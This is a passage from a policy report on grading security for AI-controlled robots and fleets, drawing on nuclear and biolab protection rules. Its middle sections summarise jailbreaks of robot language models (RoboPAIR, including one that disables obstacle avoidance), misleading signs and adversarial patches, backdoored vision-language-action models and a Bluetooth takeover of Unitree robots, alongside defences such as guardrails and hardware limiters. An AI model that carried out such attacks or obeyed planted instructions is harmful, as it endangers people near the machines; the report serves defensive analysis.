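| What sets the grade | Isotope, enrichment, mass, radiation | Chemical, quantity, threat, vulnerability, consequence | Species or toxin, with mass for toxins only |
| Grades | Categories I to III | Tiers 1 to 4 | Listed agents, with Tier 1 above them |
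| Delay and detection | Nested areas with sensors | Perimeter, locks and monitoring | Three barriers and an alarm for Tier 1 |
| Response | Guards, with mock attacks for Category I | A response plan with local police | 15 minutes, or longer-lasting barriers, for Tier 1 |
| Staff | Trustworthiness checks, two-person rule | Four background checks | FBI check, continued monitoring for Tier 1 |

These parts work only in combination. A thick wall gives no protection if nobody notices the person drilling through it, so only the delay after the first alarm counts. A site stops an attack if

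delay left after detection ≥ time to check the alarm + time for guards to arrive

Suppose an intruder needs 1 minute to cut a fence, 1 to cross the yard, 3 to break into the building, 12 to open a vault and 5 to escape. The guards take 2 minutes to check an alarm and another 12 to arrive, or 14 in all.

| Where the first alarm sounds | Minutes left for a thief | Minutes left for a saboteur |
|---|---|---|
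| At the fence | 22 | 17 |
| At the building door | 20 | 15 |
| At the vault door | 17 | 12 |
| Inside the vault | 5 | 0 |

Guards can catch a thief on the way out, so an alarm on the vault door is early enough. A saboteur who wants to blow up the vault's contents only has to reach them, so the guards need an alarm at the building door or earlier. The same vault can therefore pass a test against theft and fail one against sabotage.

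### Custody of robot fleets

The older methods work well at the few places where a robot fleet's power is concentrated: the depot where hundreds of machines charge overnight, the control room, and the place that holds the update key, the secret number that lets robots check that new software is genuine.

An update key is more like anthrax than plutonium, because a thief can copy it in a second and leave the original behind. An inventory will not reveal the theft, and one copy is enough to send updates to every robot that trusts the key. The requirements for sabotage therefore apply, since the harm is done once an intruder reaches the key. A company can reduce the risk by keeping the key in a tamper-resistant device that signs updates but never releases the key itself. An intruder then has to take the device, which somebody will notice, or use it on the spot. Requiring two people to approve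 every signature makes it harder to use on the spot.

The depot itself needs a grade, and the NRC's weighted total suggests a way to set one when machines differ. A regulator might count each delivery robot as 1 and each half-tonne loader as 10, and require an alarmed building with a guard on call for any depot that totals more than 50. A depot with 35 delivery robots and two loaders would score 55. These weights would be harder to justify than the NRC's, which follow from how much of each material a bomb needs. The total should also cover every site run from the same control room, or a company could lower its grade by splitting its machines among more buildings.

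Large machines need more secure storage even when there are few of them. Locking up a 4 kg robot vacuum does little more than prevent its theft. A farm drone with a loaded weight of 600 kg should be kept in a locked building with its batteries disconnected, and staff should store any start key elsewhere. A thief could replace the drone's computer and fly it, so software protections can't substitute for locked storage.

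Charging docks deserve as much attention as the robots. A dock often supplies both power and a network connection, and it may stand unattended all night. Someone who fits a small device inside one could gain access to every robot that charges there. Nuclear inspectors use numbered seals that show whether anyone has opened a container between their visits. Seals on docks, maintenance ports and battery compartments would serve the same purpose if staff checked them and recorded the numbers. They would also help show whether someone opened a robot that went missing for two hours. Weighing a container can show that plutonium is missing, but weighing a robot can't show that its software has been altered. The operator should therefore keep a robot that has gone missing off the fleet's network until a technician has inspected it and reinstalled its software.

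The closest model for vetting people is CFATS, which covered anyone with access to restricted areas or critical assets. A robot fleet has to vet people who log in remotely as well. A driver who can steer one grocery robot might need only identity and criminal record checks. An engineer who can send software to 10,000 robots should get the ongoing monitoring that Tier 1 laboratories use, and should never be able to act alone. Many remote drivers may live abroad, where an employer can't easily verify a criminal record. If a regulator also wanted watchlist checks, the government would have to provide them.

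### Outside the fence

Two people can lift a delivery robot off the pavement and into a van in half a minute. Police will not arrive in time, and no operator could pay for guards. The IAEA advises shippers moving nuclear material by road to avoid regular schedules and, for the highest category of material, to send guards. This advice doesn't help with a delivery robot, which travels the same streets every day without an escort.

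Unlike the owner of a plutonium store, the operator can carry out part of the response by radio. If the robot reports that someone has lifted it, the control room can cancel its credentials within a minute, leaving the thieves with 50 kg of parts. They may block the signal first, for example by lining the van with metal, so the robot could protect the fleet by erasing its credentials whenever it has been out of contact for an hour. A regulator might allow a lower storage grade for such a design, as the IAEA does for spent fuel. The reduction should depend on which attackers the design can withstand, so that it does not repeat the weakness of the 1 gray limit.

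The older model fails more completely when robots are sold to the public. Nuclear plants need licences and select agent laboratories have to register, so the government knows who holds the material, but anyone can buy a robot. An attacker can buy a 35 kg humanoid instead of stealing one, and can take it apart to find its weaknesses. Guarding an ordinary robot therefore mainly protects the data in it and its trusted status with other machines. A manufacturer should never store a secret in one robot that would give access to other robots.

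Robots also make existing barriers less effective, because drones can fly over those designed to delay people on foot. NTI lists incidents involving drones at nuclear sites in Ukraine, France and the Middle East. The public text of the US design-basis threat has long included bombs in land vehicles and boats, but not drones. Site owners are bringing in their own robots to inspect pipes and patrol yards. An inspection robot in a chlorine store has the same access as an employee, so a compromised one is an insider threat. Before a robot enters, the site should check it as it would check staff, by recording who supplied it, who can command it and which software it runs. The two-person rule should also change, so that a robot working with one person counts as a witness only if that person can't control it.

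## Attacks on AI-controlled machines and the controls they call for

An attacker can turn an AI-controlled machine against the people around it by talking the AI into a harmful plan, by misleading its cameras, or by breaking into the software that runs its motors. Researchers have done all three, in some cases to robots on public sale. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo et al., 2026) traces such failures to faults of the AI model, faults of the machine, and mismatches between the two. In a mismatch, both parts work as designed but the combination does harm. An instruction to walk forward one metre is harmless in an empty corridor and dangerous at the top of a staircase, and a filter that checks only the words treats both cases the same.

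Regulators need to distinguish these faults because a better-trained model does not fix an insecure radio, and a secure radio will still transmit a harmful plan.

### Prompts that make robots do harm

Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots*, built RoboPAIR, a program in which one language model keeps rewriting a harmful request until the robot's own model returns commands that the robot can carry out. They tried it on three systems, with seven harmful actions for each and five trials per action. The driving model had to plan collisions or ignore traffic signals. For the two robots, the actions were:

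- colliding with a person
- knocking a shelf onto someone
- entering a keep-out zone
- blocking an emergency exit
- searching for weapons
- spying on people
- placing a bomb where it would do the most damage

| System | What the attacker could reach | Plain request | Simple manual trick | RoboPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's Dolphins, a self-driving model | Everything, including the weights | 5 of 35 | 35 of 35 | 35 of 35 |
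| Clearpath Jackal, a wheeled robot with a GPT-4o planner | The planner, but not the motor software | 1 of 35 | 32 of 35 | 35 of 35 |
| Unitree Go2, a robot dog that uses GPT-3.5 | Voice commands only | 3 of 35 | 34 of 35 | 35 of 35 |

The models usually refused plain requests, so their training offered some protection against a careless user, but almost none against someone who tried a little harder. The Go2 result is the strongest evidence because the robot dog had to physically perform the action for a trial to count. The Dolphins result is weaker because no car moved, and a trial counted if the model described a dangerous driving plan.

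According to the survey *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), automated jailbreaks need a lot of computing power and considerable access to the target model. That limits attacks like RoboPAIR, but the manual trick worked almost as well without automated search.

The Go2's language model could also call a function that switched off obstacle avoidance. The researchers got the model to call it, and the robot then collided with whatever stood in its path. A safety function that the model can turn off gives no protection once an attacker controls the model.

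### Signs, patterns and hidden triggers

Someone who can't speak to a robot may still be able to put something in front of its cameras. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) designed signs whose text misled models that can read both images and words. The signs' best success rates in simulation were 72.8% for a drone choosing an emergency landing site, 81.8% for a driving system and 95.5% for a drone tracking an object. On a real robotic vehicle, the best rate was at least 87%. The attacker never touched the vehicle or accessed its network, but knew its general task and could test signs on the model beforehand. Signs made without that preparation could fail, as in two examples where the driving system ignored the sign and stopped for pedestrians.

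This attack works because the system treats text in the scene as an instruction. Login rules can't prevent it, because the sign reaches the model through a camera that is working correctly.

Some newer robots use a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. Such a model may produce no written plan for a filter to check. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that places a specially computed pattern in the camera's view, using only the opening frames of the robot's movement to design it. In simulation, the attacked robot failed 72% to 90% of its tasks, depending on the type of task. The researchers report that the pattern also markedly reduced task success on real robots.

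These rates need a baseline, because robots also fail without an attacker. In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), an attacker with full access to the model made a simulated arm fail every time. But the same model failed 23.5% of the time when nobody attacked it, and 39.5% of the time with an ordinary patch in view. The attack raised the failure rate by about 60 percentage points over the ordinary patch.

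A frozen arm and an arm that hits somebody also count equally as failures. In the same study, a printed patch drove a real arm to a position the attacker chose, and the arm stayed there until the researchers removed the patch. This was a serious attack on availability, but far less serious than making the arm hit somebody.

Using several cameras does not necessarily protect a robot from attack. According to *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026), a small misleading object cut a robot's success rate by 14% to 19% when one camera could see it and by 31% to 40% when three could.

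An attacker can also tamper with the model before anyone installs it. *AttackVLA* (2025) trained hidden behaviour into models and tested three attacks in 200 trials on a real robot arm. Its own attack made the arm carry out a chosen sequence of actions, such as throwing fried chicken into a bin, in 50% of attempts. The other two succeeded in 20% and 42.5% of attempts. All three did worse on the real arm than in simulation.

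### Flaws in the robot's own software

*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) traces the Unitree exploit of September 2025 to a flaw in the Bluetooth feature that owners use to set up the robot, and reports that it affected the G1, H1 and R1 humanoids and the four-legged Go2 and B2. An attacker within Bluetooth range could use credentials shared by every robot to gain unrestricted control of the robot's computer and keep it. The exploit did not involve the AI model.

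*Beyond Model Jailbreak* (2025) describes more faults of this kind in the Go2, including a fixed encryption key and hardware ports that let someone with physical access replace the robot's software.

*The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025) gives the G1 a B+ for security, but good engineering elsewhere in the robot did not make up for the Bluetooth flaw. Two layers of encryption protect its configuration. One used the same key on every robot, and the researchers recovered it. The other depended on the individual robot's hardware and withstood more than 500 attempts to break it. An attacker who came in by Bluetooth could bypass both layers.

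*Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) warns that the Bluetooth flaw could let one compromised robot infect others nearby. At a demonstration in Shanghai, a hijacked humanoid reportedly compromised a second one. A staged event can show that such an attack is possible, but not how often it would work or against which models.

There is little research on this kind of fault. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) classifies 58 studies of attacks and 61 of defences by where the attacker gets in. Half of the attack studies involved cameras and other sensors, and half involved the interface that turns the model's output into actions, with some overlap. Only 6 attack studies and 2 defence studies covered the robot's internal messaging, network or cloud services, and only 4 of each covered communication between robots.

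### From the laboratory to the field

Laboratory success rates measure how often an attack works when skilled people have time to prepare it, but not how often anyone will try. Liu and colleagues warn that their counts reflect researchers' attention rather than the frequency of real attacks. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), another survey, treats physical attacks and threats to whole fleets as areas that are still maturing.

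Some of the figures probably overstate the danger. Liu and colleagues point out that a model may accept a harmful request that the robot cannot carry out, because an object is out of reach or a collision limit stops it. The strongest results often rely on access to the model's weights, which a passer-by would not have. Many come from simulators or from a single arm on a bench. The language models that Robey and colleagues tested are also old, and newer ones may refuse more requests, but the test would have to be repeated to find out.

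Other results apply directly outside the lab. The Go2 is a commercial product, and the Bluetooth flaw was in robots that customers already owned. A real attacker can also make repeated attempts and needs only one to succeed.

Graders can reasonably assume that an attacker who can speak to a robot, or put something in its view, will eventually control its plans. A model's refusals should therefore not lower a machine's physical grade. This assumption is about what an attacker could do, so it doesn't require an estimate of how likely an attack is, which the research can't provide.

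### Guardrails and their limits

A guardrail checks the model's plan before the robot acts on it. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents one called RoboGuard. It uses a separate language model that never receives the user's messages. This model uses the robot's current map to turn a few general rules, such as not harming anyone, into specific constraints, such as not entering the area where a person is standing. An ordinary program then compares the plan with the constraints and replaces any plan that breaks them.

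The researchers tested RoboGuard in simulated offices and outdoor areas, with 210 trials for each kind of attack.

| Attack | Harmful plans without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Fixed jailbreak wording | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| RoboPAIR, prepared on the unguarded robot | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| RoboPAIR, adapted to the guardrail's inputs and outputs | Not tested | 2.5% |
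| RoboPAIR, with full view of the guardrail's workings | Not tested | 5.2% |

RoboGuard achieved these results without blocking any of the safe tasks. But the last two rows matter most for a security requirement, because real attackers study the defence they face. Full knowledge of the guardrail more than doubled the attack success rate, and repeated attempts would raise the attacker's chances further.

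In 35 attempts on a real Jackal robot, RoboGuard reduced the success rate of RoboPAIR attacks from 100% to zero. With so few attempts, the true rate could still be as high as about 8%, and the researchers say the simulated scenes were harder.

A mathematical proof shows that RoboGuard's final plan will satisfy the constraints, but not that the constraints are right. The researchers report that some tests required the guardrail to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool. When they stopped the separate model from reasoning step by step, harmful plans in one set of tests rose from 4.3% to 12.8%. RoboGuard also needs an accurate map. All the attacks in the test were prompts, so the results don't show how well it would work if a misleading sign or pattern also corrupted the map.

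Defences borrowed from chatbots have worked less well. In *Jailbreaking Embodied LLMs via Action-level Manipulation*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied three of them to robots and found that each gave only limited protection.

Many newer guardrails check the robot's movements as well as its plan. Liu and colleagues collected 61 defence studies, 46 of which covered the interface between the model and its actions. They caution that a checker built on the same model or fed the same sensor data as the planner may share its weaknesses, and that large models can be too slow to check every movement. They propose fast geometric checks for hard limits, with a language model reviewing the plan less often. Because a robot that never moves would pass any attack test, they also want researchers to report false stops and delays.

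### Signatures, isolation and a safe stop

A high physical grade should require controls that still work after an attacker has taken over the model or even the robot's main computer. One such control is a digital signature on every remote command and software update. A part that the main computer can't alter should check the signatures, because the Bluetooth flaw gave attackers control of the whole main computer. Each robot should also have its own key, tied to its hardware. The G1's encryption supports this, since the layer with a shared key was broken but the layer tied to the hardware was not.

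Signatures do not protect against a prompt from an approved user or a sign in the camera's view, so they have to be combined with limits on what even a valid command can do.

The grade should also require isolation between units, so that no robot accepts commands, updates or setup instructions from another. Each robot's setup radio should work only after someone presses a button on the machine, and should switch off when setup ends. Robots that work together can still share maps and positions, but Liu and colleagues advise designers to assume that some members of a group are compromised and to check the data they share against independent evidence. Isolation means that staff have to set up each robot separately, and it doesn't stop a malicious update that reaches every robot from a common server.

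Cutting the power stops a wheeled robot within a short distance, but a walking humanoid falls over and could injure the person who pressed the emergency stop.

For legged robots, a high grade should require a stop that slows the machine, lowers its body and locks its joints before cutting the power. This stop needs working sensors, battery power and some computing, so a simple switch isn't enough. It also has to run on hardware that someone who has broken into the main computer can't reach. Inspectors should trigger it mid-stride, on a slope and with a full load.

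Attackers can also exploit a robot's stop function. Liu and colleagues describe attacks that freeze a robot or repeatedly trigger its safety responses, and a delivery robot that freezes in a road is dangerous. A remote stop command should therefore carry a cryptographic signature. A stop button on the robot has to work for anyone, so the operator must accept that a prankster can press it.

### A limiter that the model can't change

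The most important addition is a limiter, a small separate controller between the main computer and the motors. It enforces maximum speed, force and area, whatever commands the model sends. It should have its own sensors, no network connection, and settings that staff can change only with a physical key. Its program should be simple enough for engineers to test exhaustively. The main advantage of checking at this point, as Liu and colleagues note, is that the robot can still block a dangerous movement after the defences around its prompts, cameras and plans have failed.

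Of the three caps, the one on area is the hardest to enforce. The limiter can measure speed from the turning of the motors and estimate force from the current they draw, but an attacker may be able to fake the satellite signals or camera images used to locate the robot. Magnetic strips in the floor are harder to fake from a distance, and a door too narrow for the robot confines it without a sensor.

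A limiter could reduce or prevent four of the seven actions in the RoboPAIR tests on robots. A speed cap softens a collision, a force cap makes it harder to push over a shelf, and an area cap keeps the robot out of forbidden zones and away from emergency exits. A limiter would do little about searching for weapons, spying or placing a bomb, all of which a robot can do slowly and gently. It also checks each movement separately, so it can miss harm that builds up over many permitted steps. These gaps are a reason to keep guardrails as well.

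The limiter lowers the machine's physical capacity, so it may also lower the machine's grade. Suppose a warehouse uses a 600 kg wheeled robot that can travel at 2 m/s. The table compares it with the same robot capped at 0.25 m/s, using the formulas for kinetic energy and for contact with a person's chest.

| | Top speed 2 m/s | Capped at 0.25 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Kinetic energy | 1,200 J | 19 J |
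| Predicted impact force | about 1,900 newtons | about 240 newtons |
| Time to cross a 100 m hall | 50 seconds | 400 seconds |

The capped robot is below the 280-newton limit for brief contact between collaborative robots and workers. If each grade represents ten times the energy of the one below it, the robot drops two grades. It would also need a force cap, because a slow 600 kg machine can still crush someone against a wall.

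The speed cap makes each trip eight times as long, so some operators will prefer the higher grade and its stricter security. Others may want the cap only when people are nearby. In that case, the grade should be based on the uncapped speed unless locked doors keep people out whenever the cap is off.

A speed cap is less effective for a humanoid. Limiting the 35 kg model to 0.4 m/s reduces its walking energy from 70 J to about 3 J, but a fall still releases 200 J. A regulator that takes falls into account should leave the grade unchanged unless the robot also has a safe stop.

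A cap should lower a robot's grade only if someone with full control of its main computer can't exceed it. A speed limit in the main software, like the Go2's obstacle avoidance, should not count. Changing a cap that does count should trigger a new rating. If the warehouse uses its key to raise the limit to 1 m/s, the robot's energy rises to 300 J and it moves back up one grade.

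## Combining the data scale and the physical scale

The same language model can run a chatbot, a toy and a humanoid robot, and each needs different protection. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) uses the term "embodiment gain" for the abilities a model acquires when connected to sensors and motors. A regulator therefore has to grade the whole system, including its data and its machine, and needs a rule for combining the two grades. Two proposals from 2025 partly do this.

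### RAND's pyramid for robots

*Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), a RAND paper, considers what could happen if an attacker took over large numbers of robots. In its hypothetical example, drones and driverless vehicles carry explosives to the fuel tanks around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, while other vehicles block the roads that emergency services need. About a million people live or work in the area. The paper does not estimate the probability of such an attack.

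The framework is a pyramid with three layers. The bottom layer is safe design: a robot should work safely around people, and if it breaks down it should move somewhere it can wait for repair. The middle layer is security against tampering and hacking. The top layer is law, including liability, standards and bans. The paper recommends that governments "mandate specified levels of security" but doesn't define any levels, so a regulator would have to take them from elsewhere, such as the four levels of IEC 62443.

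The paper lists sample policies for mobile robots. Regulators could require a robot to:

- run on narrow AI, and not on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a human can
- stay below set limits on speed, range of motion and torque
- accept software updates only while parked at an authorised charging station and connected by wire
- ignore wireless signals from unauthorised sources
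- obey radio emitters that mark places it must not enter
- broadcast its location and status to people and machines nearby

Some of these policies conflict. Every receiver that a law requires gives attackers another way in, and someone who imitated a keep-out signal could stop a whole fleet. A status broadcast that helps pedestrians would also help a thief find the robot. Wired updates would stop an attacker from sending false updates by radio, but a malicious update from the manufacturer's server would still arrive through the approved cable. The rule against AGI would need a test for which models count as AGI, and it would not have prevented the attacks by Robey and colleagues, which worked on a robot dog that used GPT-3.5.

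Vermeer and colleagues also want the rules to depend on where a robot works. They would impose few rules on a robot vacuum in a home or an office and more near vulnerable people or on a military base, and they would ban it from a military command centre. They consider general-purpose robots more dangerous than specialised ones because an intruder can do more with them. They therefore apply the cybersecurity principle of least functionality, which means leaving out any feature the task doesn't require. For example, an intruder can't use a cleaning robot to open a valve if it has no arms, or to film if it has no camera.

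They worry most about robots that combine high mobility, dexterous hands and enough on-board computing to run an AGI model. They suggest banning such robots in some sensitive places or regulating them carefully. They would ban weapons on all civilian robots. They would also ban fully autonomous operations that make and deliver hazardous materials, unless the benefits justified the extreme risk. They concede that bans are hard to enforce, because a company can design a robot that technically meets a definition but defeats its purpose, and there may be too few inspectors to check large numbers of machines.

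Vermeer and colleagues cite the institutions that oversee aviation and finance as imperfect examples. In American aviation, the FAA sets safety rules, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents, and the Transportation Security Administration deals with deliberate attacks. These agencies took decades to develop, often in response to disasters. Financial regulators try to prevent failures that spread from one firm to the whole system, a danger similar to that of a flaw shared by many robots.

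### Certification by risk category

Perlo and colleagues draw on the RAND paper but propose a simpler mechanism. National bodies would test and certify an embodied AI system before the public could use it. Each system would have a "model card" that describes its training, safety test results, safeguards and intended settings. Regulators could make it illegal to use the system outside those settings, and could audit manufacturers to enforce this.

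The tests would vary with the system's capabilities and the sensitivity of its setting. Perlo and colleagues say, for example, that an AI toy and a driverless limousine should face different requirements and thresholds. They leave technical experts to define the categories in between. They also note that few reliable tests exist and that laboratories now checking materials and locking mechanisms could not be expected to evaluate AI.

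The toy and the limousine are easy to rank because almost everyone would put the limousine in the higher category. It's harder to rank a toy that records a child's conversations against a garden robot that has a blade but records nothing. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) finds little consensus on how much risk is acceptable in homes and public places, so a regulator can't look up the answer.

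### Three rules, seven systems

The scales below simplify those in earlier sections. The data scale uses the Justice Department's threshold of 10,000 people for health data. The physical scale assumes that an intruder controls the system completely.

| Step | Data the system sends or keeps | Worst that an intruder could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing personal or confidential | Injure nobody |
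| 1 | Ordinary data, or sensitive data only in passing | Cause minor injuries |
| 2 | Sensitive data on a household or on up to 10,000 people | Kill one person or a few |
| 3 | Sensitive data on more than 10,000 people | Kill dozens or more |

The worked table applies three rules to seven systems. The high-water mark takes the higher of a system's steps on the data and physical scales. The matrix is a grid of the two scales, and in this version each cell contains the sum of the two steps. Under separate grades, each scale sets its own duties, which are light at step 1, substantial at step 2 and strict at step 3.

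| System | Data | Physical | High-water mark | Matrix | Separate grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot without memory | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Light data duties |
| Hospital records assistant | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | Strict data duties |
| Toy robot | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Light duties of both kinds |
| Home humanoid | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | Substantial duties of both kinds |
| Delivery drone | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | Light data duties, substantial machine duties |
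| Driverless truck | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 | Light data duties, strict machine duties |
| Agent that runs a water plant | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 | Light data duties, strict machine duties |

The ratings depend on details that a real assessor would have to check. The hospital assistant can read the files of 50,000 patients but can't change them or control any equipment. The toy has a microphone and no camera, and someone could trip over it. The humanoid weighs 35 kg and maps and films the home. The drone weighs 25 kg when loaded. The water plant agent sets the chlorine dose, and nothing checks its commands. Adding an independent program that rejects dangerous doses would lower the agent's step on the physical scale.

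The high-water mark is the easiest rule to apply and the hardest to cheat, because a low rating on one scale can't offset a high one on the other. But it gives the hospital assistant, the truck and the water plant agent the same grade. If each grade has one baseline, the hospital has to buy an emergency stop for a system with no moving parts, or the truck company has to protect its motorway footage as strictly as psychiatric records. The case for the rule is also weaker here than for confidentiality, integrity and availability, where NIST uses it because a failure of one usually leads to failures of the others. Data and physical capacity are less closely linked.

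The matrix accounts for systems that are dangerous in both ways, and it raises the home humanoid to the level of the truck. That may be too high, since a hijacked truck could kill dozens of people. Adding the two steps also ranks the humanoid above the hospital assistant, although the assistant could expose the records of 50,000 patients. The sum treats one step of data as equal to one step of physical harm, but the steps are only ranks, so the gaps between them may not be equal. A regulator could fill in the cells by judgment instead, but would then have to decide how many leaked medical files are as bad as one death.

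Grading data and physical power separately avoids having to compare them. This follows the IAEA, which grades theft and sabotage separately, and IEC 62443, which lets an operator set seven targets for one zone. The hospital needs encryption and short data retention, while the truck company needs signed commands and an independent limiter. Some controls protect both the data and the machine, including logins, software updates, access logs and checks on staff. These should follow the higher of the two grades, so the truck's logins would have to meet step 3. Separate grades still require two assessments and can miss harms that cross from one scale to the other.

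### Cox's critique of risk matrices

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Tony Cox examined grids that combine a harm's likelihood with its severity, like the one in ISO/SAE 21434. He showed that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. It can give very different risks the same rating or rank a smaller risk above a larger one. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats one of his examples, in which a matrix from a US military standard ranks two fuel leaks in the wrong order.

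Suppose a risk matrix counts any chance below 10% as low and any loss between $1 million and $10 million as serious. One robot has a 9% chance of causing a $9 million loss, an expected loss of $810,000. Another has an 11% chance of causing a $1.2 million loss, an expected loss of $132,000. Both losses count as serious, but the second robot falls in a higher likelihood category, so the matrix ranks it as the greater risk even though the first robot's expected loss is about six times as large.

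According to Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains Cox's article, the matrix gives worse results when severe harms are also the rarest, and a random ranking can then be better. Attacks on robots may well follow this pattern, with exposed cameras fairly common and fatal hijackings very rare.

This problem doesn't arise in the grid of data and physical capacity, because neither axis measures likelihood. But Cox's point that very different risks can get the same rating applies to all three rules. For example, step 3 of the physical scale includes both a truck that could kill dozens of people and a chlorine store that could threaten thousands. More steps would help, but assessors could dispute each extra boundary.

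Defenders of matrices argue that they are useful even when imprecise. Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, says matrices start useful discussions, make priorities more consistent and help a workshop produce results on time. In a separate article, he notes that Cox called for using matrices with caution and explaining the judgments behind them, not for abolishing them. He also thinks the one table of consequences in Cox's article is a poor example of how to define consequences. These are a practitioner's observations and don't show that people who use matrices make better decisions.

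Cox also proposed a minimum test, that every risk in the top category should be larger than every risk in the bottom one. In a matrix that passes, no top cell shares an edge with a bottom cell, so there must be at least one category in between. A regulator could apply this test to a matrix before adopting it. Replacing the matrix with a full calculation would require attack probabilities, which nobody has for robots.

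### Where one scale affects the other

Data from a machine can help someone misuse that machine. Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* reports that Azdoufal's login gave him access to the camera feeds, microphone audio and maps of thousands of DJI robot vacuums. TechRadar adds that he could have steered any of the machines and seen internet addresses that revealed their approximate locations. A burglar with the same access could check whether a house was empty, learn its layout and move the robot out of the way. A vacuum can do little harm, but the same flaw in a humanoid would be much more serious.

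If data would help an attacker use a machine, one remedy is to protect that data at least as strictly as the machine's physical grade requires. A truck's position and live video are ordinary data at step 1, but a hijacker needs them to find a crowd, so they would move to step 3. The drone's live video and route would move to step 2, and the water plant's tank levels and dose limits to step 3. The truck company's old footage of empty roads would stay at step 1.

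A machine that moves can also reach data kept off outside networks. A hospital may keep its archive on computers with no outside connection, but a cleaning robot can drive in and film the screens. *Cybersecurity AI* describes the G1 humanoid as a threat of this kind. The robot connected to outside servers within five seconds of starting, and with the right tools it could launch cyberattacks from inside a building. The researchers found channels that could carry its audio and video but couldn't confirm that the recordings left the robot.

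The data grade of a mobile robot should therefore depend on both the files it holds and the rooms it can enter. A vacuum that rates step 1 in a corridor would rate step 3 in the archive. The hospital could restore the lower grade by keeping the archive door shut, or by buying a vacuum that has no camera and finds its way by touch.

Safety measures can also create sensitive data. Perlo and colleagues want robots to carry "black boxes" that record sensor input, and if possible the AI's reasoning, in the minutes before an accident. They acknowledge that these recordings would give data thieves another target. This risk is smaller if the recorder overwrites itself every few minutes and saves a recording only after a collision.

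### One flaw, ten thousand robots

The table rates each machine separately, so it leaves out the danger of a common-mode compromise. Suppose there are two fleets of 10,000 humanoids each. In the first, each robot has an independent 1% risk of compromise in a year. In the second, all the robots share one flaw, and there is a 1% risk that someone exploits it that year to compromise them all. The expected number of compromised robots is 100 in both fleets.

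| | Independent risks | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number compromised | 100 | 100 |
| Most likely result | About 80 to 120 robots | None, with 99% probability |
| Chance of losing all 10,000 | Practically zero | 1% |

A city's emergency services could plan for about 100 incidents spread over a year but not for 10,000 at once, so they would not treat the two fleets as equal. An insurer that looked only at the average would charge the same for both. Suppose each hijacked robot does one unit of harm up to the 200 that the city can cope with, and each one beyond that does ten. The expected harm is then about 100 units if the risks are independent and 982 units (1% of 98,200) if the robots share a flaw.

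Real fleets fall between these extremes. For *n* robots that each have a probability *p* of compromise, the typical spread around the average, or standard deviation, is

spread = √(*np*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*))

where *ρ* is the correlation between any two robots, from 0 for independent risks to 1 for a shared flaw. The spread is about 10 robots when *ρ* is 0 and about 1,000 when it is 1. A correlation of only 0.01, which an assessor could easily overlook, already raises it to about 100.

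Robots from one manufacturer usually share software, an update server and often an AI model, so assessors should assume a high correlation unless the company can show otherwise. *SoK* (2025), a review of humanoid security, warns that a poisoned update system could silently install tampered software across a fleet, and that models from outside suppliers could contain malicious behaviour that starts only under specific conditions. This weakens the common precaution of sending each update to a few robots first and watching them for a day, because the hidden behaviour may not appear in that time.

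A company could divide its fleet into four groups of 2,500 with different software and different update keys. If each group has an independent 1% risk, the expected number of compromised robots is still 100, but the chance of losing the whole fleet falls to one in 100 million. The chance of losing at least one group rises to almost 4%. If the groups had different keys but the same software, a flaw in that software could still compromise all of them.

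A server that manages a fleet of robots can need a higher security grade than any one robot. For example, a server that updates 10,000 home humanoids and stores their video holds sensitive data on perhaps 25,000 people and could direct every robot at once, so it belongs at step 3 on both scales. The company can lower the server's data step by keeping video in the home, and its physical step by fitting each robot with a limiter that no update can change.

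Officials would also have to find out who was responsible. *Infinite Potential*, a RAND report (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), describes four runs of an exercise about a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI agent. They also stressed that a government needs a detailed response plan before the crisis. The need to identify who was responsible is a reason to require any server that commands a large fleet of robots to keep logs that an intruder can't erase.

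### How the EU AI Act grades

The EU's AI Act grades an AI system mainly by its use. Under Article 6, a system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that EU law requires an outside body to check. It can also be high-risk because it has a listed sensitive use, such as hiring, policing or safety in the water supply. Article 15 requires every high-risk system to have an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity and to resist attempts by outsiders to alter its behaviour, and the Act sets no stricter level above that.

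This approach can give very different results from the scales. The hospital assistant is at the highest data step in the table, but holding medical records does not make a system high-risk. If the assistant only retrieves files, it probably falls outside Article 15, and the GDPR governs its security. The water plant agent is probably high-risk, since a failure could poison people. The law requires "appropriate" security from the plant's supplier but does not specify whether that means IEC level 2 or level 4.

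In July 2026 the European Union postponed these duties. They now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems with listed uses, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products. The Commission's AI requirements for machinery must also apply by the later date. Systems already on the market when the duties take effect are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption covers later units of the same model, so a supplier that sells its first water plant agent in November 2027 could keep selling the same design without meeting Article 15. Even exempt agents must comply by August 2030 if they are intended for public authorities.

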